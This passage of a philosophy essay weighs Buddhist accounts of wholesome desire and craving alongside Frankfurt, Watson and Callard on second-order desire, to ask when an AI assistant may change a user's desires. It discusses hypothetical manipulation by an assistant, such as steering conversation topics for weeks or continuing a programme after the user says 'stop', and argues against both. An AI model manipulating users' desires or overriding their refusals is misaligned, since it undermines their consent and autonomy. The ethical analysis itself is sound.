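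Payutto and Ṭhānissaro would agree about most ordinary cases. The donor who gives for praise makes her happiness depend on other people's opinions, so Ṭhānissaro would expect her to suffer for it. They differ more over the frightened patient. Payutto counts taking medicine in a panic as craving, while Ṭhānissaro's questions would lead to a more mixed verdict, since the patient suffered from the fear but recovered and hurt nobody.

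They also disagree about good intentions that turn out badly. Suppose a man reflects calmly on his health, decides that fasting would be good for him, and makes himself ill. Payutto can say that he had chanda but didn't know enough. By the definition in *Desires*, his desire was unskilful because it didn't lead to happiness, though he couldn't have known this until he tried fasting. A definition based on results is easier to check, but people can't use it to decide in advance which of their desires to trust. Presumably this is why Rāhula has to ask about his intentions first.

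### Is the distinction circular?

Payutto says that nobody can have chanda for something unwholesome. He argues that people do bad things out of ignorance and craving, whereas chanda arises when someone has set aside their likes and dislikes and seen what is truly beneficial. If he is right, one must decide that a desire's object is good for the person who has it before calling the desire chanda, so the label can't be used as evidence that the object is good.

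A woman might think carefully about her life and decide to spend most evenings drinking wine with friends. She knows the risks, isn't trying to impress anyone, and is calm about her decision. Payutto's rule would still classify her desire as craving if she is after the pleasure. She could reply that pleasure in good company is part of a good life, and that he is only disagreeing with her about what is good, not identifying a hidden fault in her desire.

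He concedes that people acting from chanda can make mistakes if their understanding is too shallow, so he thinks wholesome desire has to go with wisdom. This concession makes his position more believable, but it is hard to say where shallow understanding ends and ignorance begins. He explains the violent reformer by saying that craving, conceit and fixed views have overwhelmed the man's chanda. He may be right, but he could give the same explanation whenever an apparently wholesome desire turned out badly, so no example could count against the claim that chanda is always for something good.

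The definition of kusala (wholesome) depends on the Buddhist goal. Webster quotes Damien Keown, a scholar of Buddhist ethics, who defines it by what people must pursue to reach enlightenment. Webster regards that definition as fairly uncontroversial. On this definition, wholesome desires are those that lead towards nibbāna. Someone who doesn't share that goal may accept that the definition correctly separates wholesome desire from craving and still wonder why the distinction should matter to them.

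The best reply is that the judgment about what is good rests on a claim about suffering, which people can check. Calling a food nourishing also involves a judgment about what is good for the person eating it, but people can test that judgment by seeing whether they thrive on the food. Rāhula's questions are about whether anyone got hurt, and they can be answered without using the terms chanda or taṇhā. The woman with the wine could apply them to her evenings over several months. She might find that the evenings do only good to her and her friends, and then a Buddhist ought to reconsider.

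This reply largely answers the charge that the distinction is empty, but it has two weaknesses. First, Ṭhānissaro reports that the Buddha considered direct experience the only reliable basis for an opinion, but only in a person who had become reliable. If the woman finds no harm in her evenings, a teacher can always tell her that she hasn't yet learned to look, which makes the distinction circular again in a different way. Ṭhānissaro also counts results in future lives, which she can't inspect. Second, she has to accept suffering as the measure. A novelist might knowingly choose ten miserable years for the sake of one great book, and the misery wouldn't show that the choice was wrong.

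## When the wish to end craving is itself craving

The woman who wants to stop reaching for her phone at night has one more desire than she had before. If desire makes people suffer, this looks like a bad start. Philosophers call the problem the paradox of desire, and a simple version has five steps:

1. Suffering ends only when all desire has ended.
2. Nobody can end all their desires without wanting to.
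3. Wanting to end all one's desires is itself a desire.
4. So anyone who is trying to end all their desires still has at least one.
5. So nobody who tries to end all their desires can succeed.

Payutto would reject the first step, since for him only craving (taṇhā) has to end. The argument also has a gap between its last two steps. People who are still trying to end desire have a desire, but they might lose it when they succeed. Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, made this point to a brahmin who had walked to a park to see him.

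### The walk to the park

In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, the brahmin Uṇṇābha asks Ānanda what the holy life is for. Ānanda says its aim is to abandon desire (chanda), and that a monk does this by developing the four bases of success, the first of which is also chanda. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path would never end, since nobody could use desire to abandon desire.

Ānanda asks Uṇṇābha whether he had wanted to come to the park before he set out, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha says yes to both. He gives the same answers about his persistence, his intent and his deliberation over whether to go. Ānanda says an arahant is in the same position, because whatever desire he had to become an arahant subsided when he became one. Uṇṇābha agrees that the path has an end after all, and becomes a lay follower.

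This is a good answer to the fear of an endless path. Uṇṇābha didn't need a second desire to get rid of his desire to go to the park, because that desire ended when he arrived. But arriving presumably didn't end his other desires, such as wanting dinner. The comparison explains how the desire that drives the practice ends, but not how the practice ends all the others.

Readers have disagreed about which chanda Ānanda meant when he said the aim was to abandon it. In a note to *The Brahmin*, his Pali Text Society translation of the discourse, F. L. Woodward quotes the old commentator, who took it to be craving. On this reading, a monk uses a wholesome desire to get rid of an unwholesome one, and Uṇṇābha was confused because Ānanda used one word for both. At one point Woodward's translation has Ānanda speak of abandoning "this sensual desire", where the other version has only "that desire".

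Payutto argues in *Buddhadhamma* that the commentator was wrong. In Ānanda's comparison, the desire that subsides is the same one that got Uṇṇābha to the park, and everyone agrees that the chanda among the four bases is wholesome. So Ānanda must mean that a monk abandons wholesome desire by carrying it out. If people insist that the first chanda is craving, Payutto is willing to treat the conversation as a play on words.

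If the commentator is right, the walk is an odd illustration, because Uṇṇābha did not go to the park to get rid of some other desire. Payutto's reading implies that people take up the holy life to abandon a desire they could have avoided by not taking it up. It seems more likely that Ānanda was using chanda broadly, for every desire that an arahant no longer has, and discussed only one of them because Uṇṇābha's objection was about that one.

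### Ending by abandonment and ending by accomplishment

Payutto draws a general rule from the conversation: "Craving ends by abandonment; chanda ends by accomplishment." People should drop a craving at the point where it arises, but keep up a wholesome desire until they have done what it was for. The desire then ends without further effort.

Someone who wants to mend a gate stops wanting to once it shuts properly, and the repair usually lasts a few years. Someone who wants to check their phone also stops wanting to once they have checked it, but the wish may return in ten minutes. Both desires end when satisfied, so the important difference is whether they return. A craving tends to return because the person wanted a pleasant feeling or a firmer sense of self, and neither lasts.

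The rule fits projects better than it fits kindness. A mother's wish for her children to be well can be chanda, but she never finishes with it. Payutto also holds that arahants, who have nothing left to do for themselves, keep acting from chanda to benefit others, and he lists "unremitting wholesome desire" among the Buddha's own qualities. So reaching nibbāna ends the wish to reach it, while other wholesome desires continue. If so, the first step of the paradox is false, because suffering can end in someone who still has wholesome desires.

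The rule also limits the woman's wish about her phone. If the wish is wholesome, it will end when she has stopped reaching for the phone at night, and the assistant will then no longer have a wish to act on.

### The dispute in *Philosophy East and West*

The philosophers John Visvader, A. L. Herman and Wayne Alt argued about the paradox in the journal *Philosophy East and West* between 1978 and 1980. None of them discussed Uṇṇābha in these exchanges, but Alt reached much the same answer as Ānanda.

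Visvader started the debate with an article on philosophies that undermine themselves, which he compared to Uroboros, the snake that swallows its own tail. One of his examples was the instruction "Give up desires". Alt quotes his reasoning in *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*. Visvader argued that someone cannot begin to give up all their desires unless they want to, so they have to start by adding a desire, and if they take the instruction seriously they should give up that one too. He added that people who drop the desire to give up desires go on suffering as before, while those who keep it add to the cause of their suffering.

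Herman's argument, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1979), depends on distinguishing three desires. The first is the desire to be without desire. The second covers the ordinary lusts, cravings and needs that a Buddhist wants to eliminate. The third is whatever new desire results from having the first. He then argues as follows:

1. The desire to be without desire leads to a further, resulting desire.
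2. The desire to be without desire is really just another ordinary desire.
3. The resulting desire is also just another ordinary desire.
4. If both are ordinary desires, nobody can eliminate ordinary desire.

Herman thinks people can lose all their desires, but not by wanting to lose them. He added a fifth step to the argument, which he took from Madhyamaka, a school of Mahāyāna Buddhism. In this step, people who fully understand that there is no way out stop trying, and this "letting go" either leads to nirvana or is nirvana.

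Herman's second and third premises need more support than he gives them. He considers whether the desire to be without desire might be good and useful, and different in kind from other desires, but he rejects this "primarily because the Buddhists themselves seem to reject it". Many Buddhists don't reject it, as the right effort formula shows. Herman also counts the need for food and shelter as desire, and Alt points out that on this definition nobody could be free of desire, whether or not there is a paradox.

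Alt replies to Visvader that someone can start to give up desires by acquiring one. If you tell me to jump, I have to bend my knees first, which moves me in the wrong direction, but I am not disobeying you. Alt also rejects the claim that the new desire only adds to suffering. A beginner may well feel anxious about living up to the Buddha's moral precepts, but the anxiety should fade as their conduct improves.

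Alt replies to Herman that whales and elephants are both species of mammal, and nobody infers from this that mammals can't be eliminated. Herman would have to show that one of his special desires can't be eliminated, and Alt sees no reason to believe that. The desire to eliminate ordinary desires might lead to a desire for a teacher, which ends when the person finds one or discovers that they don't need one. The desire to eliminate ordinary desires also ends once those desires are gone, because the person has got what they wanted.

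Visvader (1980), in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"*, thought the comparison with jumping was incomplete, because an instruction to jump doesn't forbid bending one's knees, while an instruction to give up all desires does forbid acquiring another. He preferred the case of a man who must get rid of all his tools and acquire no more, but can do so only by buying a tool-carrier. The man carries the tools out and then puts the carrier down too. Buying the carrier breaks the instruction at first, but it lets him end up with no tools.

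According to Visvader, the last desire is much harder to put down than a tool-carrier. By this stage students have learned that wanting things gets results. They may have lost one particular desire after another and still have what he calls the "desiring mind", which was also behind their wish to give up desires. Either they don't notice it, or they try to get rid of it by wanting it gone. He thought this was when Zen teachers set their students apparently absurd tasks, such as expressing the truth of Buddhism with neither speech nor silence.

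Herman (1980), in *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism*, replied that he had meant a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility. He compared it with the paradox of hedonism described by Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian: people who aim too single-mindedly at pleasure tend to get less of it. But the passage he quotes from Sidgwick counts against him. Sidgwick declines to infer that the pursuit of pleasure is "necessarily self-defeating and futile", and recommends only that people put the aim somewhat out of sight. If the two cases are alike, someone who wants to be free of desire should think less about the goal and more about the practice. That is close to what Alt had said, and it gives no reason to think the person will fail.

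Alt was right about the logic, since a desire can help bring about its own end. But Alt's argument does not address Visvader's worry, which is about psychology. For example, a man can give up drink, then sugar, then television, and become steadily more pleased with himself.

Webster first became interested in Buddhist ideas of desire through these articles, but came to think that they largely rested on a mistaken view of Buddhism. All three writers treat desire as much the same whatever its object. Webster asks Herman how anyone arrives at letting go, since the paradox starts again if they have to want it. He agrees that people must give up even the desire for nibbāna to reach it. But he doesn't think it helps to rank nibbāna above a cigarette, since people can grasp at either. He concludes that the canon contains "a partial map" of desire rather than a paradox.

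Distinguishing chanda from taṇhā does resolve the logical paradox. If only craving has to end, and people can want it to end without craving, there is no contradiction. But Payutto himself warns that people may long for nibbāna because they imagine a pleasant place to live, eternal life, or the destruction of the self, and that these longings are craving and get in the way. The woman with the phone can therefore want to be free without contradicting herself, but her wish may still be craving.

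The people who most need wholesome desire probably do little of the wise reflection that produces it. If starting on the path required wholesome desire, many people could never start.

### "In dependence upon craving, he abandons craving"

Ānanda also addresses this in a discourse that dhamma.gift titles *The Bhikkhunī*. A nun sends him a message that she is gravely ill and would like him to visit. When she sees him coming, she covers herself from head to foot and lies down on her bed. She is apparently in love with him and only pretending to be ill. In a Chinese version, she uncovers herself instead, and Ānanda looks away until she is ashamed and gets dressed.

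Ānanda sits down and tells her that the body comes from food, craving, conceit and sexual intercourse. A monk can rely on each of the first three to abandon it. For example, he eats only to keep his body going and support his practice, and in time he abandons food. But for sexual intercourse, Ānanda says, the Buddha has called for "the demolition of the bridge". The nun gets up, admits that she has behaved foolishly and asks him to accept her confession, which he does. According to the commentator, her passion for him had gone by the time he finished speaking.

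He explains the point about craving with a monk who hears that another monk has become liberated and wonders when he will do the same. Later, "in dependence upon craving, he abandons craving". The example for conceit is almost identical, except that the monk thinks, "Why, so can I!" People who take up running because a colleague ran a marathon may have similar thoughts.

Payutto thinks the first monk's wish is clearly craving, because the monk sees liberation as something outside himself that another person has and he would like to possess. But Ānanda described a monk's wish to become an arahant as chanda when he talked to the brahmin Uṇṇābha, also at Kosambī. He called the same wish taṇhā when he talked to the nun. Perhaps he had two different attitudes in mind, or perhaps monks often had both at once and he chose the word that suited the listener.

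The old commentator on this discourse says that the monk's present craving is unwholesome, but that he should still pursue it because it does not lead to rebirth and he relies on it to abandon the earlier craving that did. He must eventually give up his attachment to the present craving too. In a note that dhamma.gift quotes, the commentator similarly says that the monk may use the food he eats now but should abandon any craving for it.

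The Nettippakaraṇa, a manual in the Burmese Buddhist canon for interpreting the discourses, goes further. In Webster's translation, it divides craving into "two types", skilful and unskilful. Unskilful craving leads to further rebirth, and skilful craving leads to abandonment. Its example of the skilful kind is someone who wonders when they will reach the peaceful state in which the noble ones live, longs for it, and grieves because they are not there yet. It calls this craving wholesome, despite the grief, because its object is liberation. It divides conceit in the same way, and counts a conceit as wholesome if people rely on it to abandon conceit.

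The commentator calls the monk's craving unwholesome, while the compiler calls that sort of craving wholesome, but both would let him act on it. The commentator was probably following the Abhidhamma, in which greed is always unwholesome, whatever it is for. The compiler judges craving by what it leads to. His approach is closer to Ṭhānissaro's definition of a skilful desire, and it shows that even taṇhā does not always have a bad sense.

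Modern scholars have disagreed about how much this matters, and Webster discusses three of them. K. N. Jayatilleke thought the wish for nirvana was a "master desire", distinct from self-centred desires, that removes them and then ends itself. Bruce Matthews thought wholesome craving was at best a stepping stone. In *Two Cheers for Taṇhā*, Robert Morrison claimed that without craving there would be no Buddhist spiritual life, and so no Buddhas.

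Webster asks why Jayatilleke's master desire should be a craving at all, when chanda fits that role much better. He also thinks that Morrison ignores the other kinds of desire that Buddhists can draw on. He argues that being better than something worse does not make an act worth praising, and gives the example of punching his doctoral supervisor, which would be better than bombing a canteen. That seems right as a reply to Morrison, but it does not affect Ānanda's more modest claim that a monk who starts out with the wrong sort of wish can still make progress.

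The Buddha used the same method on his half-brother Nanda, promising him celestial nymphs if he kept practising. Nanda practised to get them, but he came to see the real purpose of the practice and became an arahant. Payutto classes this promise with the father's offer of a trip to the cinema.

### Wanting to be rid of oneself

Craving for non-existence is harder to recognise than the craving of the monk in Ānanda's example, who longs for something. People who crave non-existence want to get rid of something, and they may describe that wish in much the same words as someone who wants to be free.

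Suppose a man has spent most of his savings on old watches in online auctions. One night, after losing another few hundred pounds, he tells an assistant that he is sick of wanting things and wishes he could stop wanting anything at all. He may have read that the Buddha recommends this. But he says it because he is disgusted with himself and wants to be rid of the man who keeps bidding, not because he is thinking about what life would be like with less craving.

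Payutto explains how such a wish arises. When people get what they like, they want to go on being who they are. When they keep getting what they dislike, they may turn against themselves and want to escape, and in the extreme case they want to die. Payutto gives the example of a man who wants to die because his beloved is about to marry someone else. If a friend tells him that she hasn't married yet and surely still loves him, he will give up the idea at once, because he wanted death only as a way out of a situation he couldn't bear.

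The same question applies to the man with the watches. Suppose one of the watches turns out to be rare and worth more than he has lost. If his wish to stop wanting things is gone by the next morning, it was probably aversion to having lost money and to seeing himself as a loser. If he is pleased about the money but would still like auctions to have less power over him, some of his wish was chanda. Payutto describes the wholesome desire for nibbāna as delight in a mind free of greed, hatred and delusion, and a person can feel this delight without hating the mind they have now.

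Checking whether he uses the right Buddhist words doesn't help much. Nirodha, "cessation", is the usual term for the end of suffering, but one discourse lists a craving for cessation (nirodha-taṇhā). According to Webster, some scholars take this to be a noble craving for nirvana. The Vibhaṅga, however, defines it the same way as craving for non-existence, as a passion that goes with the belief that the self comes to an end. Buddhists also speak well of disenchantment (nibbidā), in which people lose interest in things because they see them clearly. An observer may find it hard to tell a disenchanted person from a disgusted one, since neither pursues those things.

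### How pure does an aspiration have to be?

Requiring the user's aspiration to be wholesome, so that the assistant never acts on a disguised craving, would make the aspiration rule stricter than the Buddhist sources. Ānanda's monk wanted what another monk had, and an assistant that insisted on chanda would have turned him away. The commentator thought the monk's wish was unwholesome but still said he should pursue it. If people's motives are as mixed as Payutto thinks, the stricter rule would also probably exclude almost everybody.

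Not every craving can serve as a starting point. Ānanda refused to treat the nun's desire for him as one, and the craving he did accept was for liberation. The monk in his example also abandons craving himself. This takes him "some time", during which he is training and can discover that his reasons have changed. The man with the watches would have no such chance if an assistant simply made him less interested in things. The wish that came from his self-disgust would be satisfied, and he would have no reason to examine the disgust again. If the assistant instead helped him close his account and then work out what he was hoping for each time he bid, his wish could start as disgust and become something better.

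## Second-order desire and consent to being changed

The woman who wants to stop reaching for her phone has a desire about one of her other desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) called this a second-order desire, which is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as check a phone. Herman later made the same distinction in the dispute over the paradox of desire, eventually saying that the wish to end desire is "of a different order of desiring", a remark that Webster found useful.

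The aspiration rule relies on an idea like this, because it treats one of the woman's wishes as permission for an assistant to work against another. But both wishes are hers, and it isn't obvious why the wish to be free of the phone should take priority over the wish to pick it up.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt starts with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but doesn't want to take it. People who want to have a desire usually also want it to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

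Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and gives in every time. He wants the drug and he wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. By siding with that desire he makes it "more truly his own", so he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two desires and doesn't care which wins. A third is delighted to be addicted, and would try to revive his craving if it ever faded.

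According to Frankfurt, people have freedom of the will when they are free to have the will they want, and the unwilling addict lacks this freedom. Heyman (2017) turns this into a test for actual drug users and proposes that addicts pass if they do not want to desire drugs and manage to stop craving them. Heyman adds that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years, so many people may pass.

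This seems to give the aspiration rule what it needs. An assistant that helped the unwilling addict would be taking his side against a desire he has disowned, while the contented addict and the wanton would give it nothing to act on. But Frankfurt sets no standard for how people form their second-order volitions. He says they may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming them, and that the volitions need not express a moral view. His unwilling addict may hate the addiction because he sees what it is doing to his family, or just because he is disgusted with himself, like the man with the watches.

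### Watson's objection

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is only another desire, so to add one to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". The woman wants her phone and also wants not to want it. She may then wish she were less strict with herself about phones, which is a desire about her second-order desire. If a higher desire always outranked a lower one, this third desire would prevail until she formed a fourth, still higher one.

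Frankfurt anticipated this and thought that someone could stop the series by identifying decisively with one desire, after which no question about higher orders would arise. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If the commitment itself matters, then people could just as well commit to a course of action, and the theory wouldn't need orders of desire. I can't see a good way for Frankfurt to answer this. Lecture notes from Pomona College include an exercise in which students look for someone who would be freer acting on a first-order desire than on the second-order desire that opposes it. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful, and who wishes he didn't love it, is probably an example.

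Watson instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. People's values are the ends and principles they would set out, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as part of a good life. They usually first ask what is worth doing, and their second-order desires follow from the answer. If the woman thinks that sleep and reading matter more than her messages, she has a reason to want her urge to check the phone not to prevail, and any authority her wish has comes from that reason.

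Like Payutto, Watson holds that the object of a desire doesn't reveal which kind it is. Someone may want to eat because they are hungry, because they want to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant, and these desires differ in where they come from. He also compares two men who turn away from sex. One has decided celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, though he thinks he is giving up something good. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in going without. The contrast may help with the man and his watches. If he can still say what he enjoyed about them, he is probably less likely to be acting from self-disgust.

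But values, like second-order desires, can be unwholesome. A miser may calmly judge that money matters most and wish he felt fewer generous impulses. Watson would say this wish reflects the miser's own standpoint, while a Buddhist would still call it craving.

### Wholesome desire at both levels

The distinction between chanda and taṇhā is separate from the distinction between first-order and second-order desire, and there are examples of every combination. Chanda and second-order desire are easy to confuse because a monk's wish to abandon unwholesome states is both.

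| | Wholesome (chanda) | Driven by craving (taṇhā) |
|---|---|---|
| **First-order desire** | Wanting a clean room | Wanting a drink |
| **Second-order desire** | Wanting to be less greedy | Wanting to lose one's appetite in order to be admired |

A cleaner who wants a room to be clean for the people who use it has chanda without thinking about her own desires. Someone who wants a drink for the pleasant feeling it brings has an ordinary craving. A man who notices that he always takes the largest portion, and wants to be less greedy so that others get enough, has a wholesome desire about a desire. A woman who wants to lose her appetite so that people will admire her figure also has a desire about a desire, but hers is a craving for existence, because she longs to become someone others admire.

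As in Payutto's criteria, the motive determines whether the wish is chanda or taṇhā. If the greedy man wants to change mainly so that people will think him a saint, his wish is taṇhā.

The woman who wants to lose her appetite might fully meet Frankfurt's conditions. She sides against her hunger, struggles with it, and feels defeated when she eats. An assistant that acted on any second-order desire would help her lose her appetite. The cleaner's desire is entirely wholesome, but she has not asked anyone to change what she wants. An assistant that acted whenever it found chanda would try to change her desires anyway.

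Consent doesn't fit anywhere in the table because it is an act rather than a desire. Adults can consent to cosmetic surgery out of vanity, and a surgeon who thinks their reasons are shallow still has their permission. A man may sincerely and wholesomely want to give up smoking without having allowed his sister to hide his cigarettes. To consent, he would have to tell her that she may. The phone owner's aspiration is a good reason for an assistant to offer help and some evidence that she would accept it, but she gives permission only when she says yes to something in particular.

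### Wanting what one cannot yet appreciate

Watson's account fits a woman who wants to put down her phone because she already values sleep. It fits Ānanda's monk less well, because he has never been free of craving and could not say in any detail what is good about that freedom.

Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, separates two ways of changing oneself. In self-cultivation, people change to serve a value they already have. Callard stopped being a vegetarian while visiting relatives in Hungary because she cared about being a good guest and the food they cooked always contained meat. She also tried to enjoy the meat, since she thought a good guest should. In aspiration, people try to acquire a value they don't yet have. When Callard began a doctorate in classics, she could have said only that she hoped for a fulfilling life. She gradually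 came to see what was good about the subject as she worked through thousands of pages of translation.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) calls an aspirant's reasons "proleptic". Such a reason makes partial sense to the aspirant now, but only the person they are trying to become will fully understand it. According to the abstract of Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), aspirants know their appreciation is defective and feel a need to improve it. They don't fit Frankfurt's scheme because they neither identify with the outlook they are trying to acquire nor feel alienated from it. They have partly acquired it, and it conflicts with the outlook they are leaving.

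The woman is cultivating herself if she only wants more sleep, but she is aspiring if she also hopes to become someone who can sit through an empty evening without looking for anything to fill it. Someone who is aspiring can't be expected to explain exactly what she would gain. A rule that required her to understand the goal fully would allow help with small habits but forbid it for the deeper changes Buddhists care about most.

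Callard also argues that parents, teachers and lovers can have a great effect on someone, but typically only if the person takes part. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, she counts a change as the person's own work if they make it in response to what they take to be reasons. Her best teacher would listen intently and then often reply only "Another sentence", and Callard would be surprised to find that she had one. An assistant could do something similar by asking the woman what last night was like without the phone. If it instead made the phone seem duller while she was talking about something else, it would leave her out of the process.

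This account can settle only so much, because Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better and argues that her distinction applies only to such changes. A bystander watching a young man work hard to appreciate a violent ideology therefore has to decide whether the ideology is worth appreciating before calling him an aspirant. Payutto's claim that nobody can have chanda for something unwholesome led to the same difficulty. The aspiration rule doesn't require the change to be for the better, so the aspiration may be a bad one.

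### What valid consent requires

Doctors normally need a patient's consent even when they are sure the treatment will help. Medical ethicists generally hold that the patient must have adequate information, be capable of making the decision, and make it voluntarily. Consent covers only what the patient agreed to, and the patient can withdraw it.

Suppose the assistant offers the woman a month's programme. Every evening at eleven, it will ask what she hopes to find on her phone and remind her how she said she felt after she last looked. The programme is meant to make the phone attract her less, and the assistant tells her so.

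She needs information about the method, how well it works, the alternatives, and what else it might change. If she mostly hears from her friends by phone, she may end up caring less about hearing from them. The wording matters too. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard the odds of surviving than when the same odds were given as a risk of dying. An assistant that promises her freedom from her phone may get a different answer from one that says she will care less about her messages.

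The assistant can't tell the woman what being changed will feel like, just as a surgeon can't tell a first-time patient what an operation will feel like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Sarah Moss's view that other people's reports can show how likely an outcome is, provided you know you are not an exception. If half the people who finish the programme are glad they did, the woman may have an even chance of being glad. If her son lives abroad and reaches her only by phone, those odds may not apply to her. So she can have enough information to consent without knowing how things will turn out, as long as the assistant tells her what nobody knows.

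Capacity is a fairly modest requirement. In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, it depends on whether people can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. An unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. Someone with a strong craving can usually do all four things. The man with the watches probably can too, even on the night he loses several hundred pounds, though a sensible adviser would check his decision again in the morning. If he were severely depressed, his wish to want nothing at all might be a symptom, and his capacity to consent to losing his desires would be in real doubt. Capacity does not require pure motives, so requiring it fits Ānanda's tolerance of the envious monk better than requiring chanda would.

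Voluntariness is harder to secure, because the assistant may have helped to produce the wish. It might have mentioned the effects of late nights several times in March and then asked in April whether she ever wished she were less attached to her phone. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often construct a preference while someone is asking them about it, so the question may have created the wish rather than revealed it. Doctors also suggest things to patients, and nobody thinks that a recommendation makes consent involuntary. Voluntariness depends on whether she could see what the assistant was doing and argue with it. If it gave its reasons openly and she found them good, the wish is hers even though it began with the assistant. Her consent is much less voluntary if the assistant had been choosing its topics for weeks to persuade her.

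The scope of consent is hard to settle because desires are connected to one another in a way that body parts mostly aren't. It also matters whether the woman has agreed to a change in her conduct or in her desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, and he could get that while still craving the drug every day. If the woman says "help me stop checking my phone at night", an assistant that reminds her to leave it in the kitchen has done everything she asked. It would need her further consent before trying to make her want to check it less.

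A general wish to change isn't specific enough either. L. A. Paul, an American philosopher who writes about life-changing choices, suggests that someone might rationally make such a choice out of a higher-order preference for having new preferences. Callard objects that this preference would support having a child and emigrating equally well. A user who says "I just want to be a different person" has likewise given no reason for one change over another, and an assistant that took this as consent would itself be choosing who the user becomes.

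Finally, she must be able to withdraw. A patient can leave a course of physiotherapy after two sessions with her opinion of it unchanged. But the programme changes what the woman wants, so she may become less and less likely to use her right to withdraw. After two weeks, it may have removed her wish to leave.

### When the change produces the approval

*Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes the two definitions on which Paul builds her account. An experience transforms people epistemically if it teaches them something they couldn't have learned without having that kind of experience. It transforms them personally if it substantially revises their "core preferences" or how they experience being themselves. Paul's standard example of both is having a first child.

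In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks her audience to imagine having one chance to become a modern vampire, immortal and very strong, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. But they are vampires now, and perhaps anyone who became one would say so.

The man whose assistant gradually reduced his interest in restaurants is in a similar position. He may now say he is happier cooking at home, and he may be right. But if the assistant had made him keener on restaurants, he might now say he was glad he had discovered good food. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) examine the legal standard that an intervention should leave people better off in their own judgment. They argue that this standard gives no unique answer for transformative choices,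 since people might be happy either way. They think a direct appeal to welfare may sometimes settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

A Buddhist can make such an appeal, because Buddhism holds that a life with less craving contains less suffering. But if the assistant may rely on that claim, its permission to change the man's desires no longer comes from his own wishes. The aspiration rule was meant to prevent this reasoning.

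Frankfurt's account can't help here, because it covers how a person's desires fit together now and leaves out how they came to be that way. In a footnote he imagines that somebody has deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. The addict approves of his craving as completely as he did in the original example. But how he came to have these desires matters a great deal for consent, and we can't learn that from how they fit together now.

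In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described one suspicious way for a desire to change. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. Elster called this an adaptive preference, because the fox's taste adjusts to what he can get without his noticing. If the restaurant man stopped going out because the assistant had stopped showing him anywhere good, his contentment at home would be an adaptive preference too. Elster contrasted these preferences with deliberate "character planning", which he associated with Stoics and Buddhists among others. He suggested that if the old desire comes straight back once the constraint is gone, the person had merely adapted. The assistant could therefore show the man some excellent restaurants again and see whether he wants to go out. But this test would not detect a desire that the assistant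 had thoroughly removed, because that desire would not come back either.

People who have changed are also poorly placed to judge what they lost. Watson observes that we value eating partly because we have an appetite for it, and that a person with no appetite could not fully understand why dining matters to the rest of us. People who have not yet changed are just as poorly placed to judge what they might gain. An arahant has at least known both conditions, which is some reason to listen to what arahants say about craving, but the vampires have also known both, so the same reason applies to what they say about being vampires.

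Later approval is therefore evidence about how a change turned out, and rather weak evidence if the same process produced the approval. It can't supply permission after the fact. Asking for consent at every stage helps but isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love changes people through small steps, such as a smile, a coffee and then a dinner, until decades later they have become people they could not have imagined. An assistant might get willing consent to each of fifty small changes and leave someone with desires they would have refused at the start. To guard against this, it could record what the person originally wanted and show it to them from time to time, so that they can see how much their desires have changed.

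### Saying "stop" at eleven o'clock

On the ninth night of the programme, the woman has quarrelled with her sister and badly wants to know whether her sister has replied. The assistant asks the woman what she hopes to find on her phone. She types, "Stop this. I don't want to do it any more."

There is a fair case for carrying on with the programme. She agreed to it when she was calm, and because of moments like this one. Watson describes desires that colour people's judgment, so that they think the object worth having only while they want it, and afterwards regret having been influenced. By morning she may well wish the assistant had ignored her. She might even have told it in advance to do so, as Ulysses told his sailors to keep him tied to the mast however much he begged. English judges have sometimes set aside a refusal made in panic. In *Re MB* (1997), a woman had agreed to a caesarean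 section but could not face the needle, and the Court of Appeal held that her fear had temporarily deprived her of the capacity to decide.

The case for stopping seems stronger to me. The judges in *Re MB* found that the woman could not make the decision at all, which goes much further than finding that she had a strong desire. The woman with the phone fully understands what she is refusing. In *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, Savulescu and Foddy challenge the claim that addiction compromises self-control. If they are right, a wish to read a sister's message certainly doesn't compromise it.

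The assistant also can't see why she said it. She may be craving reassurance, or she may have decided that nine nights of the same question are enough. If the assistant may disregard any refusal it attributes to craving, it can disregard nearly all refusals, because people who want to keep a desire usually feel that desire when they say so. It would also be applying a double standard if it treated a craving like that of Ānanda's monk as good enough to start the programme but not to end it.

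Wrongly continuing is also worse than wrongly stopping. If the assistant stops when she would rather it had continued, she loses a night's sleep and can restart the programme tomorrow. If it continues when she meant what she said, it is working on her mind against her will.

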